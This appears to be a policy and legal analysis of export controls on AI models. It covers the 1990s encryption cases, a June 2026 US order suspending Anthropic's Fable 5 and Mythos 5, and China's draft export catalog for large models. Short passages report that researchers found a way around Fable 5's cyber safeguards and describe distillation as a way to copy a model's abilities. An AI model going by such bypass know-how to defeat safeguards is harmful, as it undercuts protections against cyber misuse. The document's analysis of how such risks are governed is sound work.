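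The government also relaxed its rules for commercial products, but kept more control over them. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes a system in which companies submitted products for review before selling them and later reported their exports. Officials could still review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces.

The courts probably deserve only part of the credit for loosening the controls. By the autumn of 1999, five House committees had approved a bill to loosen them, and software companies had been lobbying for years. The government relented before any final ruling forced it to. It still treated encryption software as a special case, which is why the current publication exclusion has a separate condition for it.

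### Are model weights speech?

No court in the encryption cases considered anything like a file of model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Judging by *Freedman*, the agency would have to meet a deadline, the government would have to prove its case, and a court could overrule the agency.

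Several writers think the First Amendment gives model weights little or no protection. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still regard a government restriction on releasing open models as a prior restraint, which suggests that classifying weights as unprotected would not settle the legal dispute.

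The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. An article in Lawfare goes further and describes language models as "pure speech" because developers build them out of human expression. Restrictions would then have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American constitutional law. The article concedes that the point is contestable.

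Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It argues that a chatbot's answers are not messages from one person to another, but accepts that some laws on AI systems and their weights could be unconstitutional. Salib compares a model's output to loudspeakers, which the First Amendment protects less strongly because they help people speak but are not speech themselves.

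Rozenshtein's argument fits the encryption cases best. Both courts protected source code because people read it, but nobody reads weights, which are closer to object code. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on object code, partly because Bernstein had given the court no evidence that cryptographers use it to express anything. A developer defending open weights could try to supply such evidence. Researchers exchange weights to study how models work, though studying an object does not necessarily make it speech.

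If a court did protect weights, the test in *Junger* would require the government to show that restricting American weights reduces a real harm. That would be difficult if a Chinese developer had already published an equally capable model. But Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, expects courts to defer to the agencies that run export controls.

A company that only wants to sell hosted access could rely less on these cases. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish, and the Ninth Circuit distinguished scientific ideas from "encryption products." Even a ruling that publishing weights is protected speech could leave the government free to regulate running them for customers.

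### How weights differ from encryption code

One student wrote the encryption program Snuffle, and by 1999, 512 foreign companies were making or distributing encryption products. Training an AI model near the frontier takes thousands of advanced chips, so few organizations can produce one, and a government can identify them before they publish. Controls on producers therefore look more practical for weights than they were for encryption.

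But a small number of producers matters less once one of them publishes its model weights. In the 1990s a foreign company often had to write its own encryption product or license someone else's, and then persuade customers that the encryption was sound. Today a company that wants a capable model can download one that a competitor's government failed to restrict. An American control on publication would keep such models off the market only if every other country with a capable developer had a similar control.

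Running costs are a more lasting difference. PGP worked on an ordinary home computer, so anyone with a copy could use it fully. Kimi K3 needs a cluster of processors that most individuals and many companies cannot afford, so they have to use it through a hosting company. A government can regulate that company even after the weights are published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still work on published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Governments have less of this advantage with models small enough to run on people's own devices.

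Model weights are also too large to export as a printed book, as PGP's supporters did with its source code to use an exemption for print. At two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page, Kimi K3's weights would fill about a billion pages. That hardly matters while developers can post weights online without a license. If a government restricted online publication, people could still pass the files around on disks, but they could not use a print exemption.

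Encryption also differs from model weights because both ends of a connection need compatible encryption, so an American bank dealing with a foreign customer often had to use the weaker export standard. A company can run whichever model it likes, even if its customers run different ones. Restrictions on weights are therefore less likely to hold back a whole market as the 40-bit limit did, and companies can switch more easily to a model that the restrictions do not cover.

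## The June 2026 US order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two AI models that were already in use. Encryption controls in the 1990s had failed to contain programs that anyone could copy, but the American developer Anthropic had kept its models' weights and offered only hosted access, so customers had nothing to copy. The order worked within hours, and it stopped much more use than the government had asked Anthropic to stop.

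### Release, warning and shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited, but did not require, developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

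Then researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks, and their report reached the administration. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. Both accounts could be true, since the approval would have come before Amazon's report.

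At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which took effect without a public rule. The letter's main sentence, quoted in a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026), required Anthropic to get an individual license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." "Foreign person" covers foreign companies and everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. An Anthropic engineer working in San Francisco on a work visa was therefore a foreign person.

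Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* lists the transactions that needed a license: sending a model out of the United States, moving it between foreign countries, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. Violations carried criminal and civil penalties.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company apologized to customers and objected that one narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

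Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes an export control expert as saying that Commerce had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

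Many observers suspected that retaliation was another motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated after the June order. An administration official said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats. The choice of target fits the retaliation theory, but Amazon's report also concerned only Anthropic's model.

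### Easing and withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost every day after the order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift it. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to him to ask what evidence Commerce had, who could restore access, and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

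Lutnick eased the order on June 26, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 organizations were approved, all of them American. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

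Fable 5, the safer version, remained under the full restriction for a few days after Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, became available again. That makes sense if officials were worried mainly about who was using the models, since they could vet a hundred organizations but not the general public.

On June 30, 18 days after the order, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. This last commitment gave the government some influence over models that Anthropic had not yet built. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances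 changed.

Fable 5 also returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The older Opus 4.8 handles the blocked requests.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, testified at a House hearing in July that no interagency review of the order had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce.

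His answer may cover only one of the two legal grounds. The four House members had cited a separate provision, 4817(b)(2)(B), which they read as requiring Commerce to consult other agencies and give public notice before it identifies an emerging technology to control. If they are right, Commerce must follow that process when it relies on section 4817, whatever its ordinary practice for is-informed letters.

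Kessler also drew a lesson for other developers from the order, telling the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June executive order. Developers no longer have much reason to regard that process as entirely voluntary.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When a customer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, only the answer crosses the border, not the weights, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has exported anything. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) treats the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model as separate legal questions.

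The weights are the easiest case for Commerce because they are technology that someone can hand over. A foreign national at Anthropic who works directly with them probably receives a deemed export. But a control on weights alone would have barred some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards, without affecting any ordinary customers.

Commerce could also argue that some of the models' answers are exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. The user plainly receives the answer, so a release has taken place. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. He also restricted answers that the models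 had not yet produced.

The order depended mostly on the remaining ground, access, and the best evidence against it is the bureau's past positions. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of software as outside export control as long as the customer received no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. The bureau's January 2025 rule on model weights did not restrict hosted access either.

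The House also seems to have assumed that the bureau lacked this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau control remote use of items under its jurisdiction. But legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has, so the bill does not prove that the bureau lacked it.

The main argument for the government's position is based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, access to the model resembles a gradual export of it. The Harvard essay compares this to object code. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the original source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat showing object code to a foreigner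 in the United States as a deemed export.

That exemption applies only inside the country, and sending controlled object code abroad can still be an export. The comparison still favors Anthropic, though, because customers of a hosted model do not receive even object code.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains why officials might still want to control access. An advanced model is dangerous because of what people can do with it, and they do not need the weights to do it. This is a good reason for Congress to consider a new law, but it does not show that existing law covers access.

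The order's breadth is a separate problem. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has regularly used is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Section 744.22 likewise concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, yet Lutnick used it to restrict Canadians and Germans. Commerce might reply that a Chinese agency could pose as a Canadian customer, so only a complete ban would be safe. Whether that justifies the ban depends on how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed.

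Some of the arguments against the order are also weak. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might invoke the publication exclusion. But although anyone could subscribe to Fable 5, subscribers could not obtain the model itself, so it is hard to see what Anthropic had published.

The government might have been able to use sanctions law instead. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but they rest on an emergency powers statute that forbids restrictions on "informational materials," which arguably include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly route within the export regulations. Commerce could describe the worrying abilities in technical terms and publish a temporary control that applied to every developer.

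Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with developers in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which removed the immediate harm and made a ruling on that argument less likely.

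Rozenshtein considers the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face. He is right about the weights, but the case against Commerce is considerably stronger on access, which is what customers pay for.

### What the order stopped

The order's doubtful legal basis did not slow its effect. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same evening. No hosting company could keep serving the models from its own copy, as it could have with an open-weight model, and no customer had a copy to run.

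The ban on foreign use became a ban on all use because Anthropic could cut off an account but could not tell whether the person using it was American. Even with a better check at sign-up, a business customer like Legion would have had to keep its Canadian programmers from using a tool that their American colleagues used. The annex of June 26 avoided this only by exempting the foreign employees of approved organizations. To restrict only foreigners, a government would need developers to verify users' nationality before an emergency arises.

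It is much less certain that the order made anyone safer. Anthropic says several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, also found the software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. If so, the order denied foreign intelligence services little that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom it showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a graver account, in which Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

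In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official described the more modest aim of keeping the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks. An 18-day pause could have helped with that even if the models' abilities were bound to spread eventually.

The order gave the government leverage. Anthropic changed its product and made commitments about later ones. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, on the day Lutnick eased the order on Mythos 5. The threat of such an order is effective against any American developer that has kept its weights private, because the developer can always switch the model off, but a developer that has already published its weights could not comply.

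### Competitors' responses and the evidence of switching

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, made its new model GLM-5.2 available to subscribers of its programming service on June 13, the day after the order. It published the weights on June 16 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model without paying for it. Z.ai's description of the model on the Hugging Face page *GLM 5.2 FP8* advertises "no regional limits, technical access without borders," apparently a reference to customers' loss of Fable 5.

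GLM-5.2 was a plausible alternative for programmers. Willison (2026) reported in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that it ranked second to Fable 5 in a comparison of models for building websites. The weights take up 1.51 terabytes, too much for an ordinary computer, but within a day of their release nine hosting companies were selling access through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Most charged $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-5.5.

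Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe Z.ai's release as a direct response to the order. They say the same of an open model from the city government of Rio de Janeiro and of Fugu Ultra, which the Japanese company Sakana advertised as free from the risk of export controls. Sakana's advertising was clearly a response to the order, and Z.ai's probably was too. But the developers did not create the models in response, since a model of GLM-5.2's size cannot be trained so quickly. At most, the order affected when they released their models and how they described them.

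The most detailed figures on whether customers switched come from *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026), which tracks OpenRouter's weekly traffic. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 percent in the week of the order to 17.6 percent in the last full week of June, while GLM-5.2's rose from zero to 6.7 percent. The analysis concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

The same figures give good reasons to doubt that. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that the order did not cover, lost 4.3 percentage points over the same period, more than Anthropic. Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5 percent, from 5.95 trillion tokens a week to 5.63 trillion, and was still roughly a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out. Some of GLM-5.2's users had upgraded from GLM-5.1, which was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. A cheap and capable new model would have attracted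 traffic that month even without the order.

OpenRouter's data also overstate how easily customers switch, because the service is designed to let programmers change models with little effort and does not record what businesses buy directly from Anthropic. Bratton, in *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models*, found that Anthropic's programming tool was keeping its lead despite complaints about price. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the shutdown, so few companies can have come to depend on it. Even in July, after its return, businesses spent less on it than on either Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6, according to billing data cited by Willison, who attributes this to its high price.

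Claims of a wider loss of confidence are mostly commentary so far. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the damage to trust will be hard to repair. Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI. Such worries may well affect which supplier a government or a bank chooses years from now. The June figures show programmers trying a new model but do not identify any customer that left Anthropic because of the order.

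## China's draft controls on exporting large models

In October 2026 China proposed its own controls on exporting AI models. Unlike the American order of June, the draft would not restrict hosted access. Foreigners could keep using the most advanced Chinese models over a network, and developers would need a license only to move the model itself abroad.

The draft is part of Announcement No. 48, which China's Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), issued with the Ministry of Science and Technology on October 16. They proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the national catalog of technologies that companies may export only with a license or not at all. The public had until November 15 to comment.

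The ministries also ordered exporters to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies. This requirement took effect the same day and lasts until a final catalog replaces it. No final catalog had appeared by early December, so Chinese developers have to register these exports but do not yet need a license under the new entries.

### The consultations of summer 2026

The Ministry of Commerce had been preparing controls for months. By early July it had called in Alibaba, ByteDance (TikTok's owner) and Z.ai (Zhipu) to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, cite a Reuters report that officials at these meetings also suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offense under the National Security Law. Later in July the Financial Times reported that the ministry was also consulting chip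 companies and that controls might cover training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

The ideas under discussion went further than the October draft. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* described possible limits on overseas access to both closed and open-weight models, including unreleased ones. The October draft does not restrict access and makes open release easy. The ministry says it listened to the main companies before drafting. The three it called in all sell hosted access, so they had good reason to ask for this outcome, but there is no public account of what they told the ministry.

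Officials also worried that technology would leave China through the sale of a company. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, 荣 (2026) writes that the case of Manus did much to bring about the new controls. A Chinese team built Manus, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own), and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, the state planning agency prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was off.

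### What exporters must register now

The announcement lists four kinds of export that a company must register:

- transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property
- licensing a technology held in China for use abroad
- a change that makes a foreign party the owner or actual controller of a technology held in China
- any other case that the ministry specifies

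The third item closely matches the Manus case. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at BZW Law Firm, warned that the duty covers cross-border investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology transfers, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). The duty also applies to exports that had begun but not finished by October 16.

Exporters decide whether a technology is on the list. They then file details of the sender and recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. Neither the announcement nor the ministry's spokesperson mentioned a waiting period or an approval, so this is a duty to notify. The ministry said it aims to learn what companies want to export and to guard against risks. Officials who receive a notice before the export still have time to telephone the company and object, and the fourth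 item lets them extend the duty without a new announcement.

A developer probably has to register before posting weights for anyone to download. None of the first three items mentions publication, but the second probably covers it because an open license permits people everywhere to use the model. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers of open models, evidently read it that way. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reports that on October 22 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster, announced that both had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) adds that MiniMax registered some models it had recently released and some it had not yet released.

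The form suits a private sale better than a public release, because a developer that posts a file on Hugging Face has no single recipient or destination to name and charges nothing.

### Three tests for a restricted model

The catalog has two parts. Companies may not export a prohibited technology, and they need a license to export a restricted one. Of the 40 proposed additions, 14 are prohibited and 26 restricted. By 荣's account of the annex, the core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of three tests:

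- its training took at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the American rule of January 2025
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world

The first two tests cover different models. Many large models, including Kimi K3, have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters for each token. Suppose such a model has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion for each token, and is trained on 40 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per active parameter per token, training takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is about an eighth of the compute threshold, but the model is still restricted because of its size. A model with only 1 trillion parameters can be restricted for its compute if it uses all of them for every token and is trained on enough tokens.

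The ranking test can catch a model that the other two tests miss. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, too few for the size test, but 荣 places it in the world's top ten. A model's status under the ranking test can also change when competitors release better models. If a Chinese model ranked eighth in June and met neither of the other tests, its developer would need a license to install it on a foreign customer's servers. If three better models, possibly all American, came out by September, the model would drop to eleventh and the developer could install the same file without a license.

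Lifting controls on a model once others have overtaken it is sensible, since it is then less worth protecting. The American rule of January 2025 had a similar feature, but it compared closed models only with the best model whose weights had been published. The Chinese ranking apparently counts every model, so a new closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic could free a Chinese one for export.

The ranking test will be awkward to use because the draft does not name a leaderboard, and leaderboards disagree, especially around tenth place. It also matters whether three versions of one model count as one entry or three. A developer negotiating a sale over several months could not be sure whether it would need a license on the day of delivery. The size and compute tests at least give a fixed answer, though more models will meet them as the industry grows. The ministry has promised to remove outdated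 technologies from the catalog, which would require it to raise those two thresholds from time to time.

The draft restricts the export of any model, whatever its size, that serves customers and was trained on "important data", a legal category of sensitive information. It prohibits export if the model was trained on "core data", the most sensitive category.

The draft restricts agent software separately, under several tests. One covers software that can coordinate at least 60 agents at once while meeting set standards for speed and consistency. Another covers software that can choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90 percent accuracy. A company could therefore need a license for an agent system even if the model inside it is small.

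### Using a model and possessing it

In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson explained that whether the rules cover a sale abroad depends on whether a restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a model on a server in Jakarta is therefore an export of the model, but answering a request from Jakarta on a server in Beijing is not.

For a model that meets one of the three tests, the draft would work as follows.

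| How the model reaches a foreign user | Treatment under the draft catalog |
|---|---|
| The developer's app, website, API or online software | Not an export of the model |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| Weights already published | Outside the catalog |
| New weights that the developer publishes | Export, with simplified licensing |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | Export, with simplified licensing |
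| A foreign customer's or hosting company's servers | Export, with an ordinary license |

The simplified procedure is "automatic licensing and other convenience measures". The spokesperson said it would basically allow companies to export as soon as they file. It also covers data centers that Chinese companies build and run abroad, and joint research that uses foreign resources. When a developer uses its own overseas cloud, the weights leave China but stay on machines that a Chinese company runs. The spokesperson said this case was included because the risk is fairly easy to control.

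The table's exclusion of lightweight versions on phones does not follow from the general principle, since a foreigner with such a phone has a copy of a model. The ministry may have excluded these versions because they are much weaker than the full model, or because Chinese companies sell phones, cars and appliances with AI inside. Products made with a listed technology are outside the controls in any case.

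The distinction between use and possession also leaves a gap, because distillation works just as well on a Chinese model. A foreign laboratory could buy answers from a restricted model through its API and train its own model on them without any export taking place. Chinese officials may worry less about this because the strongest models are still American, so Chinese developers currently get most of the benefit from distillation.

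Chinese companies might also avoid the controls by training models abroad. The American rule of January 2025 claimed jurisdiction over weights trained in other countries on controlled chips, but the spokesperson's principle concerns technology that leaves China. It might not apply to a model that a Chinese company trains from the start in Malaysia, unless the company brought restricted training methods from China.

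### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, almost three months before the announcement. At 2.8 trillion parameters, the model is well over the size limit. But the ministries excluded technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, and 荣 expects K3 to benefit from this exclusion. A hosting company in Frankfurt can therefore download K3 and run it for customers without permission from Beijing, both now and after the catalog takes effect, as long as it follows Moonshot's license.

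K3 is not strictly open source, because its license puts conditions on large businesses. If the ministry read "public domain" literally, a model with such conditions might not qualify for the exclusion. That reading seems unlikely, since it would leave out some of China's best-known open models, and the files are public regardless of how officials classify them.

The exclusion probably covers only what Moonshot has published. The draft restricts the core technology of large models, which can include training methods as well as weights. If Moonshot has not published some of its methods for K3, it could still need a license to sell them to a foreign company.

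A new model of the same size gets no such exemption. Once the catalog is in force, Moonshot will need a license to publish the weights of a 2.8-trillion-parameter successor, although the simplified procedure should make that license easy to get. It will need an ordinary license to install the unpublished weights on a foreign company's servers.

Moonshot has already released a successor of about this size, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It launched on October 24, eight days after the announcement, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls it a "3T-class" model. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) says the company built it by giving K3 much more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. At first customers could use it only through Moonshot's apps and API, which would not count as an export. The company promised the weights by November 4, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi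 K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that they were on Hugging Face by November 5.

Moonshot therefore published a model well above the 2-trillion limit while the registration requirement was in force. Yuyuan Tantian's October report named only DeepSeek and MiniMax, so it is unclear whether Moonshot registered too. Moonshot might argue that K3.1 Pro is mostly a published model with some extra training. The 2025 American rule made an allowance for such models, but neither the Chinese announcement nor the spokesperson mentioned one.

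### A foreign bank that wants its own copy

A foreign bank might want to run a new Chinese model with 2.5 trillion parameters on its own servers, so that customer records never leave its building. In this example, the developer has not published the weights and sells only hosted access.

If the two sides make the deal before the final catalog takes effect, the developer has to register it as the licensing of Chinese technology for use abroad, naming the bank, the country, the purpose and the price. The announcement doesn't require the developer to wait for an answer.

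After the catalog takes effect, the developer will need an export license. The simplified procedure for a company's own cloud does not apply, because the servers belong to the bank. The spokesperson did not explain how officials would decide on ordinary license applications or how long decisions would take. The ministry promised to make exports easier to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that 29 countries founded in July. But the promise covers capacity building, shared technology and common rules, which do not obviously include a sale to a commercial bank.

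The bank could instead use the developer's API without a license, but its data would then go to the developer's servers. The developer could also run the model in its own data center in the bank's country under an automatic license. The data would then stay in the country, but on a Chinese company's machines. The bank could also choose a weaker model that meets none of the tests, or an older one that is already public.

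The bank's remaining option is to wait. If the developer later publishes the weights, the bank can download them and build the installation it wanted without approval from any Chinese official. The developer may therefore find it harder to sell the model to one bank than to release it to everyone. The American rule of 2025 had the same peculiarity.

Cheung and Wang argue that China has reasons to favor open releases, because developers around the world improve the models, which helps make up for China's shortage of computing power, and because Chinese chipmakers can optimize their products for them. An engineer at Z.ai told them that publication changed little for security, because few people have the hardware to run the largest models at a dangerous scale, and the United States, which does, already has stronger ones. Z.ai publishes its models and so has an interest in this view, but the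 argument is reasonable for foreign governments. It is weaker for criminals, who can rent hardware.

### Will large Chinese open releases continue?

The most pessimistic of the three main readings of Beijing's plans is that large open releases are coming to an end. When Moonshot launched K3 in July, the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. After the October draft, ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reported concern that Chinese companies would find it harder to take their models overseas. A government that requires a license for each large release can refuse one before the weights are public.

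The prohibited list gives this view some support. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. Both rules are probably meant for specialized tools, but strong general models can now do both tasks. If officials applied the prohibition to a general model, no simplified license would be available, because companies cannot get licenses for prohibited technology.

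According to Maier, Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the model. This kind of step would help a developer argue that its model does not belong on the prohibited list, though Moonshot may have had other reasons for taking it.

Cheung and Wang had predicted in August that Beijing would adopt tiered control. Their best evidence was a proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University, who spoke in May at a meeting organized by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Chen suggested that developers should only have to file a notice for basic open-source technology, that frontier technology should face export controls and a security assessment, and that the most sensitive technology should in principle stay closed. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian was explaining similar ideas to the general public.

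The October draft also has three tiers: free, restricted and prohibited, so the prediction was good in that respect. But Chen wanted a security assessment before developers could publish frontier models, whereas the ministry offers them a license more or less on request. The draft is also much milder than a proposal by another Chinese scholar, Huang Li, to ban the publication of any model whose weights could help someone find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Taken literally, that ban would cover nearly every strong model.

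The third view, which is the ministry's own, is that approval will be close to automatic. Events since October mostly support it. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations within six days of the announcement. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became available for download the same week, and K3.1 Pro followed in early November. An analyst at a Chinese brokerage told Cailian Press (财联社) that the path for general-purpose open models had become clearer. The founder of an AI start-up said that companies had been cautious abroad because they had to guess where the limits were.

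The evidence is still limited. State media chose to publicize two successes, and would not be expected to report that officials had privately persuaded a company not to release a model. The ministry has published no figures on how many companies have registered or what happened to them. All of these releases also took place under a duty to notify, so they are weak evidence of how officials will use a power to refuse.

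For now, the best forecast is that China will approve most open releases almost automatically, with exceptions for models that officials consider dangerous in cyberattacks or that were trained on sensitive Chinese data. Even so, Beijing would learn of each large release in advance and could end automatic approval at any time. The American encryption rule of January 2000 was looser because Washington accepted a notice sent at the time of posting, which was too late to prevent the release.

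Chinese developers may also publish fewer large models for reasons unrelated to export controls. ByteDance already keeps its Doubao models closed. Chinese media reported a dispute at Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish all weights and managers who wanted more revenue from the API. The draft slightly strengthens the managers' case, since selling access abroad needs no license. If large open releases became rarer in 2027, it would be hard to tell whether officials had refused them or companies had kept the weights to earn more.

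## Developer licenses that bind large companies and leave individuals free

A developer can publish its model weights for everyone and still earn money from them by using the license to reserve the most profitable uses for itself. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the French company Mistral did something similar in October.

The developer claims copyright or other rights in the weights, so other people need its permission to copy and use them. The license gives everyone that permission in advance, subject to conditions. If a condition applies only to companies above a certain size or in a certain business, everyone else can ignore it, and the developer never needs to know who they are. Nothing in the file enforces the conditions, so the model works just as well for a company that breaks them.

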